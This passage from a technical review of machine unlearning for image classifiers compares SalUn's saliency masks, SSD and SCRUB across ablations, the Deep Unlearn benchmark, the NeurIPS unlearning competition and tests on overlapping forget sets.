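Habbati and colleagues argue that the masks give similar results because the gradients already determine where the network changes. They added up the squared forget-set gradients in each part of the original network and called each part's share its gradient energy. The last two of ResNet-18's four blocks and the final classifier together had about 92% of the energy on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. The retain-set gradients had a similar distribution, so the pattern is not specific to the forget set. After unlearning, the last block's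 features had changed most, regardless of the mask.

The paper gives no baseline for these percentages, but its figures for the mask imply that the late layers hold about 94% of the network's weights, which is why most of the updates fall there. A random mask would place about 94% of its free weights in these layers, and SalUn's mask placed 92%. The gradient energy per weight is no higher in these layers than in the rest of the network, and on CIFAR-100 it is clearly lower. SalUn's mask also freed a larger share of the first block (67%) than of the last (48%).

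The team's other argument is that SalUn selects much the same weights whichever class it has to forget. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index J, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Two random masks that each free half the weights have a J of 1/3, because a quarter of all weights are in both and three quarters are in at least one. The specificity index rescales J so that chance is 0 and identical masks score 1:

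(J − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3).

Masks for different CIFAR-10 classes had an average J of 0.397, which means that two masks have about 57% of their weights in common, compared with 50% by chance. This gives an index of 0.096, whereas the index would be 1 if SalUn chose the same weights for every class. These results are evidence against the claim in the paper's abstract that the masks overlap highly and have limited class specificity.

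Such low overlap could mean that the masks are specific to their class or that they are mostly noise. Comparing masks built from separate halves of a class's images would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report that test. It does report that masks built from the same images with scrambled labels shared about 80% of their weights, so the selection depends strongly on the images.

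The mask for a forgotten class also shared only about 57% of its weights with a mask built from the retain set. The two masks would be identical in a perfectly trained network, so this network was evidently well short of perfectly trained.

The appendix also reports that the overlap between SalUn's mask and an independent random mask is almost exactly what would be expected by chance. This would be true of any fixed mask, including a perfect one, so the overlap doesn't measure how well SalUn selects weights.

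### Freezing the late layers

To test their explanation directly, Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the classifier, which left 24.8% of the weights free. This should have prevented forgetting if it depended on updating the late layers, but forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs. Updating the early weights can still change what the frozen layers receive. The team accepts that the result refutes part of their explanation, since forgetting at the output does not require updates to the late layers.

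A simpler explanation for the main result is that training only half the weights, or even a quarter, still leaves many ways to lower the loss, so the choice of weights has little effect on the outcome.

Location did have one effect in the experiment. On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery was 59.0% with the late layers frozen and 25.5% with the saliency mask. The linear probe recognised nearly the same share of the forgotten class in both cases (92.2% and 92.5%). Updates to the late layers had moved the images' representations away from their old arrangement without making the class harder to separate. The prototype score can therefore be low even when information about the class is still easy to read out.

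This is one reason why the prototype results for CIFAR-100 are mostly inconclusive. Another is that the retrained reference scored only 25.5%, barely above the untrained network's 22.4%, so matching the reference is weak evidence of erasure. The scores also varied widely between seeds. When the program removed the pear class without a mask, recovery was 3.8%, 5.1% and 48.2% with the three seeds. The comparisons between the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask were inconclusive, and the team estimates that a conclusive test would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten. The linear probe's scores varied less, and by that measure the masks were equivalent on CIFAR-100 too.

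These results cover only one architecture, one loss and the removal of whole classes. The masks let half the weights change, but a smaller check on three classes per data set, with 10% to 70% of the weights free to change, found no consistent advantage for saliency. For each class, the three runs used different seeds but started from the same trained model, so they do not capture the variation between original models that Lanyon and colleagues found with SSD.

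### Whether selection limits the damage

A mask that does not improve erasure could still be worth using if it protected the retained classes. The ablation doesn't show whether any mask does this, because Habbati and colleagues do not report retained accuracy for the saliency, random or Fisher masks or for the unmasked update, in the main results or the appendix. They mention it only for the test with frozen late layers, where it stayed at the reference's level (72–74% on CIFAR-100). Tripling the learning rate in that test lowered retained accuracy by three to six points. They suggest that masks may protect parts of a model from unnecessary updates, but they don't measure this.

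*Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* (2024) compared altering top-ranked weights with altering randomly chosen ones in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The two approaches gave comparable accuracy on the remaining data at several forget-set sizes, although random selection forgot less consistently. This is partial evidence that ranking the weights did little to prevent damage in that method.

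In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about selecting weights. They identify critical weights using research on where networks memorise individual examples. According to the 2024 version of the paper, their method resets these weights and then fine-tunes only them on the retain set. Their selection rule outperformed earlier ones on both unlearning measures and test accuracy, and it worked well with several unlearning algorithms. These results suggest that the choice of weights can affect collateral damage, at least when the method resets the chosen weights instead of training them from their old values.

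### Softer masks

SalUn's threshold treats a weight just below the median completely differently from one just above it. Tran and Le (2025), in *WSS-CL*, replace the yes-or-no choice with a multiplier for each weight's update:

m_i = |2(σ(g_i) − 0.5)|, where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

and g_i is the gradient of the forget loss. The multiplier is 0 when the gradient is 0 and approaches 1 as the gradient grows. A gradient of 0.60 gives a multiplier of 0.29, and a gradient of 0.05 gives 0.025. With a threshold between them, SalUn would let the first weight take full steps and freeze the second.

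For small gradients, the multiplier is approximately |g|/2. Most gradients in a large network are far smaller than those in the example, so the formula shrinks nearly every update as well as favouring some weights over others. Part of its effect could therefore come from making smaller updates overall. Multiplying the loss by a constant would also change the mask, whereas SalUn's median threshold would still select the same weights.

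Tran and Le pair the mask with a different unlearning method. It pushes the model's predictions on forget images towards equal probabilities for all classes, then separates the features of those images from those of retained images while training on the retain set's labels. They tested it on ResNet-18 with randomly chosen forget sets, using no mask, a hard mask and a soft mask. Accuracies are in percent.

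| Data set and share forgotten | Retained: no mask | Retained: hard | Retained: soft | Test: no mask | Test: hard | Test: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 99.50 | 99.12 | 99.39 | 93.29 | 93.24 | 93.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 96.22 | 95.16 | 96.28 | 90.07 | 89.07 | 90.31 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 99.46 | 99.82 | 99.95 | 69.24 | 69.86 | 69.65 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 99.98 | 99.67 | 99.97 | 64.49 | 64.52 | 66.45 |

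The hard mask lowered retained accuracy in three of the four settings, in line with most of SalUn's own mask comparisons. It also had a larger average gap from the reference than the unmasked version in three settings. The soft mask had the smallest average gap in every setting, and its test accuracy was always higher than the unmasked version's. These gains were tiny except on CIFAR-100 with half the data removed, where test accuracy rose by about two points and the average gap fell from 4.64 to 3.44.

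The comparison does not include a random soft mask, so it cannot separate the benefit of choosing weights from the benefit of smaller steps. The paper also gives no spread for these results, and its text mistakenly describes some average gaps as minutes and seconds. The safest reading is that softening the mask avoids most of the harm the hard mask did to this method.

### When the storage location is known

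In an ordinary network, nobody knows which weights hold the information about the forget set. Two teams working with language models avoided this problem by deciding in advance which weights would store that information.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used questions and answers about fictitious authors. They first trained all of a model's weights on the retain set. They then trained only a random 10% of its value vectors, groups of weights that researchers believe store facts, on the forget set. Finally, they unlearned the forget set by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%. The localized version, which updates the same vectors, therefore targets exactly the weights where the forget set is stored.

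The researchers compared unlearning in the correct region with unlearning in a random one, both at the point where the model had lost 5% of its general performance and over the whole course of unlearning. For the second comparison, they measured the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, where a higher score means less damage for the same amount of forgetting. Across two models and four unlearning losses, the average areas ranged from about 0.44 to 0.64, and the scores for the two regions never differed by more than 0.007. Neither comparison found a statistically significant difference. With five seeds and no equivalence test, this does not prove that the regions are interchangeable, but any advantage seems to be small. Three existing selection methods did worse than random selection. On Llama 3.1, for example, they scored between 0.491 and 0.525, compared with 0.529 for random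 selection.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found in *LACUNA* that knowing which weights store the information clearly helps unlearning. They divided invented people into six groups and stored each group's personal details in a separate random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the information. A simple gradient-based method restricted to the correct weights erased the information thoroughly and resisted those attacks.

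The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in how they store the data and what they measure. Boglioni and colleagues kept the personal details to forget and those to retain in different weights, which gives a precise edit a built-in advantage. Lee and colleagues let the retain set shape every weight, including those that later stored the forget set, and they did not test whether the forgotten answers could return. Ordinary training does not assign separate weights to each group of examples either. A perfect mask may therefore do less to protect retained knowledge in a real network than in *LACUNA*, though it might still make forgetting harder to reverse.

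### What carries over to SSD

The Fisher mask in the ResNet-18 ablation is only a loose test of SSD's selection rule. It ranks weights by their importance to the forget set alone, while SSD compares that importance with importance to the full data. The mask also let half the weights change, whereas SSD changed 1.7% of weights to forget the rocket class. Even the smallest mask in the ablation covered about six times that share.

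The Fisher mask was also close to SalUn's because of how it was calculated. About 91% of its weights were in SalUn's mask on CIFAR-10, and about 97% on CIFAR-100. The program averaged gradients within each batch before squaring them. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, or four batches of 128, so the result will nearly follow the single average gradient that SalUn uses. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about Fisher importance calculated image by image. Habbati and colleagues also tried one relative rule, based on the difference between the average forget and retain gradients. It did not make the mask noticeably more specific, but they tested it on only one class with one seed.

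More fundamentally, SalUn's further training can make up for a poor choice of weights, whereas SSD's single edit cannot. There is no particular reason to expect that shrinking a random 1.7% of the weights would affect rockets more than other classes. The choice of weights must therefore matter for what SSD forgets, regardless of what the SalUn ablation found.

It is less clear whether the relative rule also limits collateral damage. Changing α changes both how many weights are selected and which ones, so the tests at different thresholds cannot separate the two effects. A matched test would shrink the same number of weights in each layer by the same factors, but choose them by importance to the forget set alone in one condition and by SSD's ratio in the other. If both models forgot equally well, the difference in retained accuracy would measure how much protection the ratio adds.

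## Benchmarks and repeated comparisons: how the rankings hold up

Papers that introduce an unlearning method nearly always rank it first. Benchmarks by researchers with no new method to promote are a better check on these rankings. Two such benchmarks include SCRUB and SalUn, but neither includes SSD, so the evidence on SSD from outside its own paper comes mostly from papers that propose a competing method.

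### Eighteen methods with equal tuning

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) removed a random tenth of the training data from two networks of similar size, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer called TinyViT. It used both networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two simpler greyscale sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), but only ResNet-18 on UTKFace, a set of faces labelled by age group. In each of these nine settings, every method started from ten separately trained models.

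Each method also got the same tuning budget of 300 trials per setting. Tuning aimed to bring the three accuracies close to those of the retrained reference and to make the forget set hard to tell from unseen images with a simple membership inference attack.

The benchmark's main accuracy measure is the retention deviation. It divides the edited model's retained, forget and test accuracy by the reference's and adds up the three ratios' distances from 1. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, SalUn's ratios were 0.98, 0.91 and 0.93, giving a deviation of 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.18. A clustering algorithm then sorted the methods in each setting into best, middle and worst groups. A method counted as failing unless it produced a usable model from all ten starting points.

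For each method, the table shows the number of settings, out of nine, in which it fell in the best / middle / worst / failed group. Speed-up is retraining time divided by unlearning time, across the settings with a reported time.

| Method | Accuracy groups | Attack groups | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8 / 1 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 3 / 0 / 0 | 4–8 |
| SalUn | 6 / 3 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 3 / 0 / 0 | 3–44 |
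| Random labelling | 5 / 4 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 2 / 1 / 0 | 4–25 |
| NegGrad+ | 5 / 4 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 / 0 / 0 | 3–14 |
| SCRUB | 4 / 3 / 1 / 1 | 5 / 3 / 0 / 1 | 3–10 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 1 / 7 / 1 | 0 / 4 / 4 / 1 | 34–515 |

The fine-tuning baseline shared first place for accuracy and tied with SalUn against the attack, although Fan et al. and Kurmanji et al. had both found it too weak at forgetting. The difference from those earlier results comes mostly from tuning. In Fan et al.'s CIFAR-10 test, the fine-tuned model still classified more than 99% of the forget set correctly. When fine-tuning was given 300 trials to find a suitable learning rate and number of epochs, accuracy on the forget set fell to 84%, slightly below the reference's 87%.

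SalUn ranked in the upper half of the 18 methods both for accuracy and against the attack. SCRUB ranked eleventh for accuracy and twelfth against the attack. NegGrad+ did slightly better than SCRUB in the group counts, which reverses their order in Kurmanji and colleagues' tests. Cadet and colleagues recommend replacing gradient ascent with NegGrad+ in future comparisons.

CIFAR-100 separates the methods most clearly, because the original model had memorised its training images but classified only 56% of unseen ones correctly. These are the ResNet-18 results, with accuracies in percent.

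| Method | Retained accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Retention deviation | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98 | 98 | 56 | 0.85 | 73 |
| Retrained reference | 100 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 49 |
| Fine-tuning | 98 | 55 | 54 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Random labelling | 100 | 55 | 52 | 0.06 | 49 |
| SCRUB | 97 | 50 | 53 | 0.15 | 51 |
| SalUn | 98 | 49 | 51 | 0.18 | 49 |
| NegGrad+ | 89 | 59 | 49 | 0.29 | 49 |
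| Masked Small Gradients | 91 | 38 | 38 | 0.71 | 50 |
| Gradient ascent | 34 | 33 | 24 | 1.61 | 55 |

SCRUB and SalUn both work here with little damage to the retained data, but SCRUB did much worse in some other settings. On UTKFace, accuracy on the retained data fell from 100% to 80% with SCRUB and to 97% with SalUn, and stayed at 100% with fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 with TinyViT, SCRUB's retained accuracy was 77%, ten points below the original model's.

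The TinyViT result may have arisen because the original model classified only 87% of its own training images correctly, while the retrained reference reached 100%. Methods that train freely on the retain set can get closer to the reference just by finishing the original training, and fine-tuning did reach 100%. SCRUB's distillation pulls the student towards the teacher's outputs, including its mistakes. The original models also trailed the reference on CIFAR-10, by four points with ResNet-18 and eight with TinyViT, so the benchmark somewhat favours methods without this restriction.

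### SalUn's mask under equal tuning

The benchmark also provides evidence on whether SalUn's mask limits collateral damage, because it gives SalUn and random labelling the same number of trials. To two decimal places, SalUn's retained accuracy was lower than random labelling's in seven of the nine settings and equal in the other two. Its test accuracy was higher in one setting, lower in one and equal in seven. SalUn had the smaller retention deviation in two settings, random labelling had the smaller one in four, and they tied in three.

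This is an imperfect ablation because each method had its own best learning rate and number of epochs, and random labelling drew new wrong labels in every epoch. It still suggests that SalUn's large advantage in Fan and colleagues' average gaps depends on how well each method is tuned. SalUn was often faster. On UTKFace, it was 37 times faster than retraining, compared with 12 times for random labelling. But speed was not a criterion in the search, so the difference partly reflects the number of epochs that happened to score best for each method.

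Two of the highest-ranked methods choose which weights to change in ways that are hard to reconcile with SalUn's reasoning. Masked Small Gradients calculates a gradient that combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set, resets the weights where this gradient is *smallest*, and then trains on the retain set. Convolution Transpose swaps the dimensions of the weight arrays in the network's convolutional layers without measuring any weight's importance. This scrambles what the layers compute, and the method then trains on the retain set. Convolution Transpose was in the best group against the attack in all nine settings and in the best group for accuracy in seven. Apparently, long enough training on the retain set can make up for a crude change to the weights, at least when the forget set is random.

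### What the group counts hide

Masked Small Gradients came first on both of the benchmark's rankings, but on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 its test accuracy was 38%, 17 points below the reference's. The clustering put this result in the middle group because gradient ascent did much worse. The benchmark then counted group memberships across nine settings, so this result had only a small effect on the method's ranking.

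The groups also mean different things on different data sets. The counts imply that SCRUB's deviation of 0.29 on UTKFace put it in the best group, although it had lost 20 points of retained accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a deviation of only 0.08 put it in the worst group, because almost every other method was closer to the reference. Influence unlearning seems to have been in the best group for accuracy on UTKFace, although its three accuracies were the same as the original model's, including 100% on the forget set. On MNIST, the original model had a deviation of 0.01, so there was almost nothing to unlearn.

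Another ranking in the same benchmark counts how often a method is on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other method beats it on both accuracy and resistance to the attack. Fine-tuning was on the frontier three times, SCRUB once, and SalUn and Masked Small Gradients never. Whether SalUn places above or below SCRUB therefore depends on the ranking.

The tuning target affects the results too. It gives each of three accuracy differences a weight of one third and adds a penalty of |2a − 1|, where a is the attack's accuracy. Each percentage point of attack accuracy above 50% adds 0.02 to the target, while each point of lost retained accuracy adds about 0.0033. If the search simply adds these terms, it will sacrifice up to six points of retained accuracy to bring the attack one point closer to guessing. This could explain why Masked Small Gradients matched the guessing level exactly on CIFAR-100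 while damaging the model so badly. An owner who cares most about retained accuracy would choose different settings for the same methods and might get a different ranking.

### Attacks on individual images

Cadet and colleagues also tried a stronger attack that tests each image separately, using outputs from many models trained with and without it. They ran it on ResNet models trained on CIFAR-10, with 64 divisions of the data and ten forget sets for each, or 640 unlearned models per method. Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose resisted the attack. Because the attack requires so much computation, the team tested only its top-ranked methods, which do not include SCRUB or SalUn.

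A less compute-intensive test used the simple attack on CIFAR-100 and counted how many of the ten starting models led to a correct identification of each forget image. For the retrained reference, the attack identified 10% of the forget images all ten times, although those models had never trained on them. If the results were independent coin flips, only about one image in 1,000 would be identified all ten times. The attack's results must therefore depend on something about the images themselves, such as how difficult they are to classify.

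This makes SCRUB's result in the same test hard to interpret. For close to 17.5% of the forget images, the attack never succeeded after SCRUB. SCRUB may have protected these images well, or the attack may have labelled them as unseen every time for reasons unrelated to unlearning. SCRUB's pattern also differed strongly between the two architectures. For some images, the attack succeeded with all ten starting models after 13 of the 18 methods, so these images seem difficult to protect in general.

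### The NeurIPS unlearning competition

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* describes the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, which was held in late 2023 and attracted 1,121 teams. They had to remove the influence of selected people's photographs from a ResNet-18 that estimated age groups. The forget set was about 2% of the training data and contained every image of each selected person. Unlearning had to finish in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

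The score measures how well an attacker can distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones. For each forget image, the organisers compared the two groups of models by the probability they gave to the correct answer. They searched for the thresholds that best separated the groups and calculated

ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − a)/b), ln((1 − δ − b)/a) },

where a and b are the attacker's two error rates and δ is a small constant. If both error rates are 30%, ε is about 0.85. If both are 10%, the groups are easier to separate and ε is about 2.2. Every further step of 0.5 in ε halves the image's points, so the second case earns one eighth as many points as the first. The final score multiplies the average number of points by the edited model's retained and test accuracy, each divided by the reference's.

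After the competition, the organisers compared seven leading entries with five existing methods and fine-tuning. Several entries beat all the existing methods. SCRUB kept high retained and test accuracy but had a low forgetting score. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the weights in the convolutional and fully connected layers before repairing the model, but it also lost the most to the accuracy penalty. All four of SCRUB's developers co-wrote the report on this comparison, so bias from a rival cannot explain its low score.

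Uneven tuning might have affected the rankings. The competitors had eleven weeks to improve their scores, while SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SalUn were each tuned over a grid of 27 combinations. The best SCRUB setting used one epoch of forgetting and retain training with no further repair epochs, a much shorter run than Kurmanji and colleagues designed the method for. The best NegGrad+ setting also used one epoch and gave the forget loss a weight of only 0.00001, which is almost the same as fine-tuning. These choices suggest that the grid had no setting where either method forgot strongly without losing too much accuracy.

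The ranking of the entries changed across data sets. The organisers tested the methods on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with either the old settings or 27 new combinations of them. Some leading entries still beat the existing methods, but random labelling beat several of them. None of the settings in the winning entry's grid worked well. In Cadet and colleagues' larger benchmark, the same entry was joint seventh of the 18 methods for accuracy and joint tenth against the attack.

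The competition also shows that rankings depend on the measure. Many papers judge forgetting by the difference in forget accuracy between the edited and retrained models. Methods with similar differences had very different competition scores, because a model can match the retrained model's average accuracy but treat individual images differently. SalUn's average gap and the competition's score can therefore rank the same models differently, even when both are calculated correctly.

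### Two tables from papers with a rival method

In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose modifying SalUn so that, at every step, it splits the gradient for each layer's weight matrix into components, ranks them by strength and discards the weakest 30%. They found SalUn to be the best of the existing methods, with SCRUB and SSD far behind.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes RELOAD, a method for model owners who have already deleted the forget set. The owner stores the total gradient over the training data when training ends, then later subtracts the retain set's gradient to get the forget set's gradient without the images. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent, resets selected weights and trains on the retain set until the model converges.

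The next table compares their results with those of the neutral benchmark. Each number is the distance in percentage points between the edited model's forget accuracy and the reference's, so smaller is better. The distances in the first five rows come from the published average accuracies.

| Study | Data and forget set | Fine-tuning | SCRUB | SalUn | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadet and colleagues | CIFAR-10, random 10% | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
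| Cadet and colleagues | CIFAR-100, random 10% | 0 | 5 | 6 | – |
| Bai and colleagues | CIFAR-10, random 10% | 5.3 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Bai and colleagues | CIFAR-10, random 50% | 8.8 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Bai and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, random 10% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 14.7 | 40.6 |
| Newatia and colleagues | CIFAR-100, random 10% | – | 18.9 | 13.1 | 74.2 |
| Newatia and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 100 images of one class | – | 27.6 | 12.1 | 68.7 |

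In Bai and colleagues' tests, SCRUB hardly changed the model. On CIFAR-10, it left both forget and retained accuracy at 100%, and its average gap of 4.71 was about the same as the original model's. But with 300 tuning trials, its forget accuracy on the same data set was 85%, slightly below the reference's. Because SCRUB's forgetting term has no gradient at the start, a low learning rate or a short run could easily leave the student close to the original model.

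Weak settings probably affected other baselines too. For a random tenth of Tiny ImageNet, Fan and colleagues reported an average gap of 15.46 for ℓ1-sparse unlearning. Bai and colleagues obtained 27.92 on the same task, with a forget accuracy of 99.96%, so their version of the method forgot almost nothing. SalUn's gap also grew, from 6.10 to 7.40, and its test accuracy fell from 59.70% to 53.30%.

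SalUn's lead over the other baselines also depends on how much weight collateral damage gets. When half of CIFAR-10 was to be forgotten, SalUn's average gap was 3.91, and that of SFRON, which weights updates by saliency instead of blocking some of them, was 4.07. The difference is well within the variation between seeds. SFRON kept a retained accuracy of 99.95%, compared with 97.37% for SalUn. The new method lowered the gap to 3.21, but its retained accuracy was only 94.86%, and its test accuracy was 89.43%, down from SalUn's 91.34%. As with SalUn's mask in the original paper, the average improved because the forget and membership scores moved closer to those of a retrained model, while the method did worse on the data the model should keep.

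RELOAD and SalUn can select opposite weights. RELOAD resets the weights where the forget-set gradient is small relative to the full-data gradient, while SalUn frees those where the forget-set gradient is large. RELOAD's last step, training to convergence on the retain set, resembles the well-tuned fine-tuning that performed strongly in the neutral benchmark, but that step alone does not seem to explain RELOAD's results. Newatia and colleagues found that RELOAD consistently beat both fine-tuning and gradient ascent, and their tests of its components indicated that each was needed.

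### Why SSD fails in opposite directions

SSD forgot far too much in one of these papers and almost nothing in the other, by Bai and colleagues. In their tests, its forget accuracy was 99.48% after removing a tenth of CIFAR-10 and 99.99% after removing half. The default threshold should produce this result when gradients are squared image by image, because SSD then selects no weights once the forget set reaches a tenth of the data.

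Newatia and colleagues report that SSD's forget accuracy was 74.17 points away from the reference model's when the forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-100. SSD's accuracy must have fallen nearly to zero, because it could be that far above the reference only if the reference classified fewer than 26% of the images correctly, which is implausible for an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier. Random forget images resemble the retained ones, so the edit probably destroyed the model's ability to classify images in general.

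The most likely cause is that the threshold α was too low for these models and this way of calculating importance, as in Foster and colleagues' milder case with the class "baby". Code that averages gradients within a batch before squaring them makes this problem more likely. The two results show how badly SSD can fail with an untested threshold, and it has no repair step to reduce the damage. Neither result is a fair estimate of what SSD can do after tuning.

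An owner could not have detected the collapse from the membership scores in the RELOAD paper. For the random tenth of CIFAR-100, SSD's score differed from the reference's by 0.15, compared with 0.20 for SCRUB and 7.39 for SalUn. A ruined model can pass such a test because it performs equally badly on deleted and unseen images.

### Why one starting model is not enough

An unlearned model's accuracy varies because training might have produced a different original model, and because the unlearning run itself may involve chance, for example in the order of the images. The total variance is the variance between original models plus the average variance between repeated runs on the same model. Repeating the unlearning run on one original model measures only the second part.

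SSD gives essentially the same result each time it is run on the same starting model, so an error bar based on a hundred such runs would have essentially no width. Between starting models, however, Lanyon and colleagues found that SSD's retained accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 points. An average over ten starting models would therefore have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and reducing that to one point would take about 120 models. Testing two methods on the same starting models helps because some of the variation affects both and cancels out of the difference.

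When a score compares distributions of models, starting every run from the same original model can underrate methods that add little randomness. To save computing time, the NeurIPS competition ran each entry 512 times from a single original model and compared the results with 512 separately retrained models. An entry that adds a lot of random noise will produce varied models even from one starting point, but one that adds little will produce 512 similar models, which an attacker can easily recognise as a group. The organisers later repeated the evaluation with fresh original models and found that using only one had underestimated the winning entry, the most deterministic of those they studied. The ranking was otherwise stable across the versions that used more computing time.

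SSD was not entered, but it would have scored almost no points under the same set-up. All 512 edited models would give an image the same probability, so however thorough the forgetting was, an attacker could identify every SSD model by placing one threshold just below that value and another just above it.

Cadet and colleagues avoid these problems by using ten starting models, and their failure rule captures some of the variation between them. SCRUB counted as a failure on MNIST with ResNet-18 because it did not produce ten usable models. But they report average accuracies without a measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell whether a difference of 0.02 in retention deviation would hold with another ten models.

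### The cost of tuning and the choice of forget set

Equal tuning budgets make comparisons fairer, but no model owner could tune this way and still save time. For CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, SalUn ran 10.7 times faster than retraining and SCRUB 3.8 times faster. If all 300 trials had taken as long as the final run, tuning would have taken as long as 28 retrainings for SalUn and 79 for SCRUB. The search also compared every trial with a retrained reference model, which would make unlearning unnecessary for an owner who had it. The competition's organisers raise a similar objection to their own evaluation, and suggest that the extra computation is acceptable only if settings carry over to new forget sets and data. The FEMNIST test suggests that they often do not.

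Giving every method the same number of trials also favors methods with fewer settings. Fine-tuning has few, so 300 trials cover them well. SCRUB has two loss weights, two batch sizes, a learning rate and separate numbers of forget and retain epochs. Its middling rank may therefore reflect how hard it is to tune as much as how well it can perform, although a model owner with limited time faces the same difficulty.

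The benchmarks also favour random forget sets, the only type of request on which Cadet and colleagues and Bai and colleagues tested classifiers. The reference model still classifies most images in these sets correctly, as accurately as unseen ones. A method therefore only needs to lower forget accuracy to the level of test accuracy, and ordinary training on the retain set can achieve much of that reduction. SCRUB's best results came from removing wrong labels and whole classes, where Kurmanji and colleagues aimed for the highest possible forget error and fine-tuning had almost no effect.

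The competition's forget set was closer to a real privacy request because it included every image of the people being removed. The reference model, retrained without those images, classified only 85.6% of them correctly, although the original model's test accuracy was 96.43%. The fine-tuned model still classified 93.6% of them correctly. When the retain set has no close substitutes for the deleted images, fine-tuning on it leaves more of their influence in the model.

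## Hard cases: overlapping data, repeated deletions and poisoned examples

Evaluations on random forget sets rarely test the assumptions behind the three methods. SSD and SalUn assume that the forget set's influence is in weights they can separate from the rest. SCRUB and SalUn assume that the retain set represents what the model should keep. All three assume that the forget set contains everything the model should forget.

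### Forgetting one kind of fish

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, tested forget sets that closely resemble part of the retain set. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-100's photographs into 20 broad classes, then made it forget one narrow category, aquarium fish. Of the 99 remaining categories, four are other kinds of fish with the same label and count as related, while the other 95 count as unrelated. In a second task, a vision transformer had to forget the dogs in Tiny ImageNet but keep the other mammals. The team wanted the lowest possible forget accuracy, not a match with the retrained reference. The table shows accuracy on the training images, in percent.

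| Method | Fish: forget | Fish: related | Fish: unrelated | Dogs: forget | Dogs: related | Dogs: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.99 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.53 | 99.77 | 99.77 |
| SCRUB | 4.47 | 58.65 | 82.67 | 8.10 | 84.15 | 97.54 |
| SSD | 37.40 | 43.75 | 76.02 | 45.43 | 82.33 | 97.74 |
| SalUn | 3.20 | 52.27 | 86.35 | 4.48 | 58.30 | 78.54 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0.00 | 98.17 | 98.44 | 0.00 | 98.95 | 98.49 |

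In both tasks, SCRUB, SSD and SalUn all harmed the related images more than the unrelated ones. An average over the whole retain set would hide much of this, because the related fish make up only 4% of it. The method from *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, included in the same test, is an extreme case.

| Retained images | Number | Accuracy after unlearning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 2,000 | 3.57% | 71 |
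| Unrelated | 47,500 | 98.37% | 46,726 |
| All | 49,500 | 94.5% | 46,797 |

The model misclassified more than 96% of the other fish, although its average of 94.5% makes the side effect look mild. SalUn had a lower average, 85.0%, but still classified more than half of those fish correctly.

SSD's selection rule explains part of its damage. The following calculation does not come from Cheng and colleagues. Suppose that a weight matters equally to all five kinds of fish and to nothing else, and that the program squares gradients image by image. Fish are 5% of the training data, so the ratio of the weight's importance for aquarium fish to its importance for the full data is 20. The default threshold is 10, so SSD selects the weight and removes 95% of its value. A weight that matters only to aquarium fish would have a ratio of 100. In this simple case, the ratio is one divided by the share of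 the data that depends on the weight, so the default threshold protects a weight only if at least a tenth of the data depends on it.

The target accuracy also matters, because the retrained reference still assigned 38.40% of the aquarium fish to the right broad class. SCRUB and SalUn reduced accuracy well below that level. SSD came within one percentage point of it, but only because the model had become bad at recognising fish in general.

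Cheng and colleagues' own method limits this damage in two stages. It first raises the forget loss while holding the loss on unrelated images at its original value. It then trains on the related images, removing from each update any part that would change the other two losses. Holding the average forget loss steady was not enough, because the forget images most similar to other fish regained a low loss while the loss on the rest rose to compensate, and forget accuracy climbed to 18.87%. The method therefore adds a term that keeps the whole distribution of forget losses near its earlier shape. The finished model scored 78.17% on unseen pictures of the related fish, compared with 80.00% before unlearning and 83.92% for the reference.

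Weak settings probably made the three older methods look worse. SCRUB ran with the weakest stay-close term that Kurmanji and colleagues had tried, and SalUn trained for three epochs instead of ten. When SCRUB removed the same aquarium fish from a larger vision transformer, accuracy was 1.93% on the forget set and 99.98% on the related images. A simpler variant of Cheng and colleagues' method, which skipped the second stage and held the loss on the whole retain set constant, scored 7.13% on the forget set and 98.30% on the related images, although accuracy on unseen related fish fell to 72.75%.

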